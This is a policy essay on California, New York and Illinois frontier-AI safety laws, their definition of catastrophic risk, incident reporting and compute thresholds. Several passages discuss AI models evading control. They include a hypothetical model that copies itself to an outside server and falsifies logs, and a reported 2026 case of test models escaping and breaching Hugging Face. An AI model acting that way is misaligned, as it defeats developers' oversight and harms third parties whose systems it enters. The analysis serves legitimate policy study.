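There is less evidence that politicians will stop regulating AI once they pass a chatbot law. Cruz resumed work on catastrophic risk within weeks of the August vote. Preemption is the more immediate danger, because it could remove existing state frontier laws in exchange for protections that do not cover the same systems. Advocates who want both kinds of rule have good reason to insist that child-safety bills leave those laws intact. They could also ask for powers that would be useful later, such as the authority for an agency to demand a company's internal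 safety tests. California's annual report on chatbots does not include these tests.

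## How California and New York define catastrophic risk

The state laws that preemption threatens most cover what chatbot laws leave out, including models that a company trains but never sells. Governor Newsom signed California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), on September 29, 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both laws now use the same definition of "catastrophic risk", which determines the dangers that developers must plan for and write about.

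Summaries of the definition tend to omit parts of it. For example, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) refers to risks from "potential uses" of a model, but the statute also covers risks from developing or storing one.

### The parts of the definition

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that what a developer does with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The risk can come from development, storage, use or deployment. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

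- (A) provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack or that, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- (C) evades the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 doesn't define "foreseeable" or "material", or attach a probability to either. Suppose a developer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that its model will help someone start a pandemic that kills ten million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, which is a strong reason to call the risk material. But a company could argue that the risk is too remote to count. Developers mostly settle such questions themselves, because the law lets them set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

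A model can "materially contribute" to a disaster without being its only cause. The word "storage" matters because someone could steal the weights of an unreleased model.

Deaths and serious injuries count equally towards the 50, so an incident with 51 serious injuries and no damage meets the definition. The law doesn't define "serious injury". It also doesn't combine casualties and damage, so an incident with 50 deaths and $900 million in damage falls outside the definition. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count. If a cyberattack wiped $5 billion off a company's market value and cost $10 million to repair, only the $10 million would count.

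Clause (B) may not cover an attack on a power grid, however damaging, if a criminal steers the model through every step, because the criminal is supplying human supervision. It probably covers an attack by a criminal who gives one instruction and walks away. Weapons are the only area where the definition clearly covers a model that helps a person who stays in charge throughout. The definition therefore leaves out much of the cyberattack risk that moved Washington to act in 2026.

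The definition has three exclusions. One covers risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This settles one dispute about uplift, because a company can excuse its model by pointing to a textbook but not by pointing to a rival's free model. It leaves open how to treat practical advice. A model may use only public facts to spot a novice's mistake in the laboratory, but no textbook discusses what that novice did wrong.

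The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which could include a military cyber operation. The last exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, since the main definition already requires a material contribution.

### Loss of control in plain language

SB 53 never mentions AGI or superintelligence, but clause (C) describes one of the main fears about them, a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The California legislature's findings list "loss of control" alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. New York's law contains the same clause, though its findings mention only "catastrophic risks."

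The duties also address this worry. Large developers must explain how they manage risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of these risks. Executive Order 14409 contains no comparable duties.

This is good evidence for the shared-rules version of the harm framing, since legislators could vote for clause (C) whatever they thought about AGI. But the clause applies only when an escape could foreseeably lead to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Legislators accepted the fear of losing control in terms of the harm a conventional disaster would cause.

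### Where the numbers came from

State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, used the term "critical harm". It set a damage threshold of $500 million but gave no number for "mass casualties". The term had more force than its successor because the bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Pho (2026) recalls in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the bill.

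Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and convened a working group. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the group's June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53 was an attempt to put those recommendations into law.

An earlier version of SB 53 set the casualty threshold at 100 people and the damage threshold at $1 billion. The enacted version lowered the casualty threshold to 50 and kept the damage threshold, which is twice the one in SB 1047. The legislature didn't explain either figure in the law's findings.

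Although the casualty number is lower, other parts of the California bill became weaker before it passed. A California State Assembly analysis describes a version that would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law has no such requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry, and that it lost safety and liability provisions.

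New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Like SB 1047, the act would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

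Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, compromised on a version that used much of California's text but kept several of New York's provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Hochul signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

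The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the original article and adopts California's definition. It halves the casualty threshold and adds evading control to the listed kinds of conduct, but it replaces the broad reference to recklessness and gross negligence with a shorter list of crimes. It also drops the ban on releasing dangerous models, which would have used the term "critical harm" to limit what a company could release. The new term, "catastrophic risk," mostly determines what a company has to document.

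Illinois adopted the same definition in SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have used the term "critical harm" and a threshold of 100 people.

### Duties, deadlines and penalties

Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define separately from catastrophic risk. Four kinds of event qualify:

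- someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

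Theft of model weights or loss of control becomes reportable if even one person is injured, and deception can be reportable without any injury. SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a slightly wider definition, which includes unauthorised access to weights that damages only property. That definition helps determine which employees the law protects but doesn't widen the company's duty to report.

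| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, with many duties starting in 2028 |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of internal risk assessments | The same, plus a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the office's costs | The same, plus a yearly disclosure statement, a share of the agency's costs and a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
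| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
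| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| First annual report on incidents | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |

Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) gives the Illinois dates. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

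The penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the acts set no fine for failing to do so. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, whereas people injured by a violation of California's companion-chatbot law can sue themselves.

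Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Illinois's audits partly address this objection, because an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents will check whether a company follows its own framework.

California has published little evidence of how its law works in practice. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a working portal where developers and the public can report incidents confidentially. In February 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), but the investigation he described concerned sexual images that Elon Musk's xAI had generated without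 people's consent. No penalty under SB 53 appears to be public. The state's first report on incidents is due in January 2027, but it won't show which company's model was involved in each incident because officials must combine and anonymise the data.

### Five invented cases

Suppose a man uses a frontier model to make a toxic gas and releases it in a railway station, injuring 60 people. Clause (A), on weapons, covers this if the model gave him expert-level help. But if 15 of the victims had only sore eyes, the remaining 45 serious injuries are too few to meet the definition. The case could also fall outside the definition if the model only repeated a publicly available manual, because public information is excluded.

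If all 60 injuries are serious, the attack is also a critical safety incident and the developer must report it. With 45 serious injuries, the duty is less clear. The attack could have hurt hundreds of people, so a prosecutor might argue that a catastrophic risk had materialised and caused some harm. The developer could reply that such a risk materialises only when the harm passes the threshold. The text allows either reading.

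An accidental leak at a chemical plant run by a model would probably fall outside the definition, because it involves no weapon and carelessness is not among the crimes in clause (B). New York's original wording, which included gross negligence, might have covered it.

**Separate deaths linked to a chatbot.** Suppose 200 people die by suicide over a year after conversations with the same chatbot. That is almost four times the number of deaths needed, but they don't qualify because the definition requires a "single incident". A lawyer might argue that one faulty update was the incident that caused every death, but encouraging suicide still isn't on the list of crimes in clause (B).

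The reporting rule could give a different result, because it has no minimum number of deaths. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control". If a court decided that the term covered a chatbot ignoring its developer's instructions, the company would have to report each death this caused. That reading seems strained, since the phrase suggests a model that its developer can't stop. The companion-chatbot law fits these deaths much better.

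A model deceives 6,000 people into sending an average of $200,000 each, for a total loss of $1.2 billion. Clause (B) includes theft by false pretence, and the loss is large enough, but 6,000 thefts are not obviously a single incident. The case would also fail if gang members supervised the calls. An unsupervised model that tricked one bank into a single $1.2 billion transfer would qualify. Because nobody suffers a bodily injury, the scams also don't count as a critical safety incident unless a court treats the whole campaign as one event.

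Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server, and engineers find it two days later and shut it down. The model has evaded control, as clause (C) requires, but has caused no casualties or damage. A catastrophic risk can still exist, because the definition covers harm that could foreseeably happen. If the escape shows that a similar one could kill 51 people, the developer's safety framework has to address that danger.

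Whether the developer must report the escape depends on the harm it caused and how the model got out. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If the model falsified its logs to hide the copying, the rule on deception could apply, provided that the episode showed materially increased catastrophic risk. If the model got out through an existing security gap without deceiving anyone, and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it.

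Something similar happened in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Pho reports that state officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Their conclusion fits the law's text if nobody was physically hurt and the models escaped without deceiving OpenAI. The public learned of the breach because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Wiener now argues that Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

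OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. As Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, the company wants developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" matters because an incident would no longer require an injury. The proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face breach but might not cover a model that escaped to a server its own developer had rented.

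The definitions of catastrophic risk exclude a gradual transfer of decisions to AI. Over ten years, banks could let AI systems decide who gets a loan, power companies could let them run the grid, and public agencies could let them draft rules that officials approve unread, until nobody knows how to take these jobs back. This case involves none of the listed conduct, because people handed over the decisions willingly, so no model evaded anyone's control, and no model committed a listed crime. There is also no single incident, and perhaps no casualty to count. Developers would have nothing to report unless a model had deceived its developer or someone had been hurt along the way.

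The definition covers a system that takes control, but it leaves out cases where people gradually stop controlling a system. Many people who worry about AGI's stakes worry about this gradual change because it affects who holds power.

### The argument over numerical thresholds

Numerical thresholds make a legal definition easier to apply. A company's lawyer can compare a scenario with a threshold of 51 casualties, but would struggle to apply a phrase such as "serious harm to society". The comparison still depends on uncertain forecasts, and SB 53 leaves enough other words undefined that its definition is less precise than it seems.

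Numerical thresholds also help build a coalition. A threshold of 50 deaths reassures legislators that a law is about disasters and won't burden every company that has a chatbot. Three states have now agreed on the same wording. Capitol News Illinois reports that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation. But thresholds probably explain only part of SB 53's success, since SB 1047 had them too and Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 was easier to accept because it didn't stop companies from releasing anything.

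A narrow scope also lets officials concentrate on a few extreme dangers. The Office of Emergency Services would learn little about engineered pandemics if it spent its time on fraud complaints, which consumer agencies already handle.

Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, as a speed limit is, and this matters little if the consequences of falling just above or below it are small. Critics can fairly call these numbers arbitrary. Nothing about AI makes 51 casualties different in kind from 50, and California changed its figure from 100 without changing its account of the danger. The $1 billion threshold isn't linked to inflation, so the law would slowly cover smaller losses. At 3 per cent annual inflation, the threshold would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. California's annual review of the act covers which models and developers it applies to, but not these figures.

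The definition's failure to cover scattered and gradual harm is more serious. In the invented cases, it covers 60 injuries at a railway station but not 200 deaths in separate homes. Other laws can deal with chatbot deaths and scams, so leaving them out of the definition does limited damage. But no frontier law deals with the gradual transfer of decisions, and lowering the casualty threshold to ten or even one would not help, because the definition would still require an incident.

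Proving causation is also difficult. Suppose would-be attackers succeed 2 per cent of the time with ordinary tools and 3 per cent of the time with a model's help. Of every three successful attacks by people using the model, about two would have succeeded anyway. A developer accused of hiding an incident could therefore argue that its model probably made no difference to the attack in question. "Materially contribute" may be an easier standard to meet than proof that the attack would have failed without the model, but the statute doesn't define how much help is enough.

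These objections are much stronger when a threshold determines what companies must report to the government than when it only determines what they must plan for. A developer writing a safety framework doesn't have to prove what caused a past attack, and it loses little by including a scenario that might kill 40 people instead of 60. Reporting, however, is central to SB 53, which California passed largely to gather evidence about AI risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, concludes that the state still needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

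A legislature could keep the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for planning and require reports of much smaller events, including escapes that hurt nobody. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses because they would learn too little, too late, from crashes alone. But a loose rule could overwhelm a small office with reports of minor faults. A narrow trigger, such as a model gaining access to a computer system without authorisation, would have brought the Hugging Face breach to California's attention without requiring a report every time a chatbot broke a rule.

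## Compute thresholds and the misuse case for them

The California and New York laws impose duties only on developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. A rule with this kind of trigger, called a compute threshold, applies regardless of what the model can do.

Developers can estimate the number of operations with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (weights) in the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

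Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the same figure. It is well below the states' threshold of 10^26. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would be above it:

6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

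Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that an Nvidia A100, a chip made for AI, can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. About 10,000 of these chips would have to run at full speed for a year to reach 10^26 operations.

Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so N should count only those. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion per token, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 4.8 × 10^24 operations. Using all 235 billion in the formula would give about 5.1 × 10^25, which would wrongly put the model over the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

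Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as training. The US executive order of 2023 did not say whether to include fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). The EU includes it, and so does California, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. In 2024 the choice rarely mattered, because fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to total training compute. It may matter more now that companies give models long additional training in reasoning, but Epoch AI found too little public data to estimate how fast this additional training is growing.

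### From a reporting rule to a veto

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, brought compute thresholds into American policy. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

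The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities". *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold is therefore openly a way to identify frontier models. Developers of models above it must evaluate them, reduce risks to society as a whole, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

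California and New York kept the American figure of 10^26 and reserved their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill New York's legislature first approved had a second test based on training costs above $100 million instead of revenue. According to MultiState, that version also covered distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate a larger one. The final law dropped both provisions.

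The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S. 5616, rests on misuse more plainly than any of these rules. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, introduced the bill in December 2024 with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It warns that terrorists or hostile states could use advanced AI to cause widespread harm. It names biological, chemical, cyber, radiological and nuclear weapons, and does not mention AGI or loss of control.

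S. 5616 would have covered any model that was trained using more than 10^26 operations, was available to users in the United States, and was either general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities.

A new office in the Commerce Department would have designed a test for these weapons risks. Developers would have run the test before releasing a model and sent the office the results. The office would have had up to 90 days to review them, and could have banned the release if the developer had not done enough to reduce the risks. Anyone who knowingly released a banned model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

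This comes close to licensing, but the word "license" does not appear in the bill. A developer would not have needed the office's approval, and the office could have chosen not to review a model at all. The bill left deadlines to later regulations, so it is unclear whether a developer would have had to wait out the 90 days. The arrangement resembles merger control, in which companies notify the government of a deal and officials can block it. The bill expired two weeks after Romney introduced it, when that Congress ended.

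The test would have measured uplift, or how much a covered model added to a person's ability to create one of these threats. Officials would have had to establish a baseline of what the person could do without a covered model. That baseline would have counted help from any model below 10^26 operations, including free models that anyone can download, so the bar for calling a large model dangerous would have risen as those models improved.

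### Dangerous models below the line

The biology condition in S. 5616 shows how poorly a compute threshold can match a fear of misuse. It covered a model designed for biology only if the model passed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's review, which runs to about mid-2025, found no public biology models above even 10^25, so the condition appears to have covered no existing model.

ESM3, one of the best-known biology models, designs proteins. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judged that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, including design and weaponisation. They call this judgment subjective, and other researchers doubt that today's biological tools add much to the danger.

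Qureshi and colleagues report that training ESM3 took 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about a ninetieth of the S. 5616 threshold but ten times the threshold for biological models in Biden's order. They attribute that figure to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations for a model of that size trained on the 771 billion tokens they report. The larger figure fits the version with 98 billion parameters, which users can reach only through the company's filtered service. The small version, which anyone can download, was probably below even the threshold in Biden's order.

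ESM3 also falls outside the European rules. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, which ESM3 can't do in the ordinary sense. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if its training took fewer than 10^25 operations, but only if the model is general-purpose.

A compute threshold suits general-purpose models better, because their hacking skill tends to rise with their general ability. It is therefore likely to cover the first general-purpose model with a new dangerous ability, but much less likely to cover the models that reach the same level a few months later.

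Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, shows how quickly that can happen:

| Model | Released | Estimated training operations | Score | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 | No | No |
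| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |

Six months after Grok 4, Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored about the same with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 while apparently staying under the states' threshold. Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the last four scores are too close to rank with confidence. But the estimate for Grok 4 would have to be about 50 times too high for its actual training compute to be below 10^25, as it is for both Chinese models.

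Researchers disagree about how fast the training compute needed for a given ability is falling. An Epoch AI researcher guesses that it falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold, though combining the same data differently gives about sixteenfold. The evidence is poor because companies rarely publish their training compute and tests go out of date quickly.

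The uncertainty matters a great deal for a fixed threshold. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to produce today. After two years it would take 2.5 × 10^25 at the bottom of the Epoch AI range, 10^24 at the central guess and 4 × 10^22 at the top. The European threshold would still cover it at the bottom of the range, but no threshold now in force would cover it at the top.

The price of using AI models is also falling quickly, but a company can halve its prices without changing how much computing it would take to train the model again. *The Price of Progress* (2025) separates efficiency gains from the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, but even the efficiency gains concern the cost of running a model, not training it.

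Developers can also raise a model's abilities after its main training run. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these improvements can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Distillation can save even more. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, a small language model kept 97 per cent of a larger one's abilities with 3 per cent of the original training compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original run's compute, so a small group has the resources to adapt a downloaded model for harmful work.

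A user can get more out of the same model by letting it work longer, as British testers found with Claude Mythos Preview, or by having it try a problem many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately, but only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with extra computation during use. The European and American thresholds he reviews all ignore computation during use.

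Openly released weights make each of these problems worse, because the user doesn't need the developer's cooperation. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software exploits. By October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best downloadable model six to seven months behind in cyber ability, within the range Britain's AI Security Institute had measured. None of these tests reports how much compute was used to train the GLM models, so they don't show whether the models exceed any compute threshold.

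### Too many models above it

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, because companies keep spending more on training. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year.

Epoch AI's list from about mid-2025 has 33 public models above 10^25 operations, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two of those with a numerical estimate, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 77 models above the European threshold and 24 above the American one by the end of 2026, and 165 and 81 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) expected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and more than 200 by 2030.

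These forecasts date from spring 2025, and outsiders can't easily check them. Epoch AI's table of capability scores has no training compute figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, two of the leading models of early 2026. A regulator with the power to demand these figures could count the models above a threshold much more reliably.

Growth in spending is a reason to raise the threshold, while growth in efficiency is a reason to lower it. If regulators keep it at 10^26, they will have to supervise dozens of models that are no longer exceptional. If they raise it, they will miss more of the efficient models that have caught up in capability. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that the threshold must come down once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by contrast, would let officials raise its threshold but not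 lower it.

### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler call training compute "an imperfect proxy for risk" and recommend using it only to choose which models to examine more closely. They would then base the developer's obligations on tests of those models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same position and warns against basing high-stakes decisions on compute alone.

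Compute has practical advantages as a regulatory threshold. Before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model, a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use. Cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the developer's code. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observed that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

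Sara Hooker, a critic of compute thresholds, wrote that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Heim and Koessler reply that she misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, because they are meant as a filter and don't have to measure risk precisely.

That reply works better for harmless models that the filter flags than for dangerous ones it misses. The developer of a flagged model fills in some forms and runs some tests, but if a dangerous model is missed, nobody runs the tests that would correct the mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 new models are dangerous and that 15 of those are among the 30 above the threshold. Regulators can then find three quarters of the dangerous models by examining only 3 per cent of all models. If more efficient training moves ten of those 15 below the threshold, the same amount of work will find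 only a quarter.

California also gave up part of the advantage of measuring compute early. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers, before they started training a model, to have safety plans and a way to shut it down. The Future of Privacy Forum describes SB 53 as focused on deployment instead, although large developers must still plan for risks from internal use.

### Compute, capability and company size

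The two main alternatives to compute thresholds are capability thresholds, which apply when a model passes a test of what it can do, and company-based rules, which apply to developers above a certain size.

| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Company-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Operations used in training | A test result, such as hacking skill | Revenue or spending on AI |
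| When the developer knows | Before training | Once there is a model to test | Before training, from its accounts |
| Dangerous models it misses | Efficient, distilled or specialised ones | Those that nobody tests, or tests badly | Those from small or low-revenue developers |
| Example | The EU's presumption at 10^25 | The NSA's classified cyber threshold | The $500 million revenue test in California and New York |

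A capability threshold is the natural choice for someone worried about misuse, because it measures something close to the danger. It would cover a small biology model that could do serious harm. But a regulator can't test every model, so it still needs a way to choose which ones to test. Testers can also miss some of what a model can do, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects tests as the main threshold because they cannot account for every risk. Even a good test doesn't protect anyone from models it doesn't cover. The White House's voluntary framework, for example, reportedly does not yet cover openly released models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

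Company-based rules hold up better as training becomes more efficient, because a developer can't escape them by using fewer operations. They can also govern how a company behaves across all its models. In practice, American legislators have added company tests to compute thresholds, so a developer must still train a model above 10^26 operations to be covered.

The FRONTIER Act's main duties would apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A higher tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A laboratory that raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence but sold nothing would fall outside both tiers, though someone worried about AGI might consider it the most important one to watch.

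### The charge of pretext

Compute tracks a model's cost and, loosely, its general ability. Someone worried about AGI would want a threshold to track these, because they want to find the most capable systems before anyone knows what those systems can do. So a critic can reasonably suspect that concern about bioweapons and cyberattacks is a pretext for controlling frontier models.

Some advocates of compute rules state the larger aim openly. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes thresholds as part of a "pause button" for AI development and describes them as a proxy for risk. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a system in which only developers who accept oversight could train potentially risky frontier models. The same compute threshold can therefore be used in a law against terrorism or in a plan to stop AI development.

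But a poor fit is weak evidence of a hidden motive. A legislator who cared only about weapons might choose 10^26 because it was easy to measure and already in Biden's order. S. 5616 in particular was poorly designed for controlling AGI. It barred officials from requiring tests for anything except weapons and cyber risks, and its veto applied only when a developer gave outsiders access, so a company could have kept a superhuman system for its own staff without risking a ban. Some of the bill's measures, such as a register of large data centres and identity checks on foreign buyers of advanced chips, would help anyone trying to supervise frontier AI, but they also make sense for keeping dangerous tools from hostile states.

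A rule can be sound even if the reason given for it only partly fits. Most countries set a minimum age for taking a driving test. Age is a crude measure of judgment, and some people below the limit would drive better than many above it. The law uses age because it is easy to check, and applicants must still pass the test. S. 5616 similarly used compute to select which models to examine and test results to determine which to ban. The 10^26 threshold was a reasonable way to select general-purpose models for that examination.

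A general compute threshold was much harder to defend for biology, because a better and equally simple rule was available. Biden's order had already paired its general threshold with one a thousand times lower for biological models. Legislators who want to prevent misuse could restore that lower figure and require tests at a lower threshold when a developer plans to publish a model's weights. They would also need rules that don't depend on the model, such as DNA screening, because some models with harmful uses will always fall below any threshold they can practically enforce.

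The stated reason for the threshold would also determine who deserves an exemption. Under a law about misuse, a developer would have a strong claim to an exemption if it showed that its very large model was useless to terrorists and hackers. Someone who supported the threshold because of AGI would want officials to keep monitoring that model, but S. 5616 would have given officials very little basis for doing so.

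## Credibility when predicted harms do not arrive

A rule that legislators justify by citing the risk of bioweapons or cyberattacks becomes harder to defend if years pass without such an attack. Opponents can say its supporters raised a false alarm, and the public may then ignore the next warning, even if it concerns a much more capable system.

### The 2028 scenario

In 2023, after prominent scientists and AI executives had publicly warned of human extinction, a writer who shared their concern cautioned on an online forum that the campaign might have succeeded too early. The writer thought AI that could threaten humanity was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps 20 or 30. The writer imagined a 2028 in which AI had delivered its promised benefits and somewhat worse versions of familiar harms, but nothing close to a catastrophe. The warnings of 2023 would then look silly, and the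 politicians who had taken them seriously would be embarrassed and harder to win over again, even though the most dangerous period was only beginning.

The writer advised campaigners to admit that nobody knows when such AI will arrive, to explain why the work can't wait, and to expect to lose the public argument for a while. The writer also advised them to work on matters such as licensing, liability and outside evaluation with researchers who study present harms, because in five years those researchers might look like the ones who were right.

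Some readers doubted that anyone would laugh at the warnings of 2023. One replied that even if transformative AI were decades away, the systems of 2033 would be impressive enough to make those warnings look sensible. The writer thought this plausible or even likely. Another reader expected people to be enjoying useful products that had caused no large disaster, and to conclude that the doomsayers had slowed down something harmless.

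About a year before 2028, the forecast of harms has held up. Chatbots have featured in lawsuits over children's deaths, and AI has caused no catastrophe. The forecast of embarrassment has been less accurate. American policy did slump after President Trump returned to office, but there is little sign that unfulfilled predictions of disaster caused it. The slump ended within weeks of Claude Mythos Preview's appearance, as the more optimistic readers would have predicted. The assumption that danger was at least a decade away also looks weaker now that models have broken into real companies without permission during testing.

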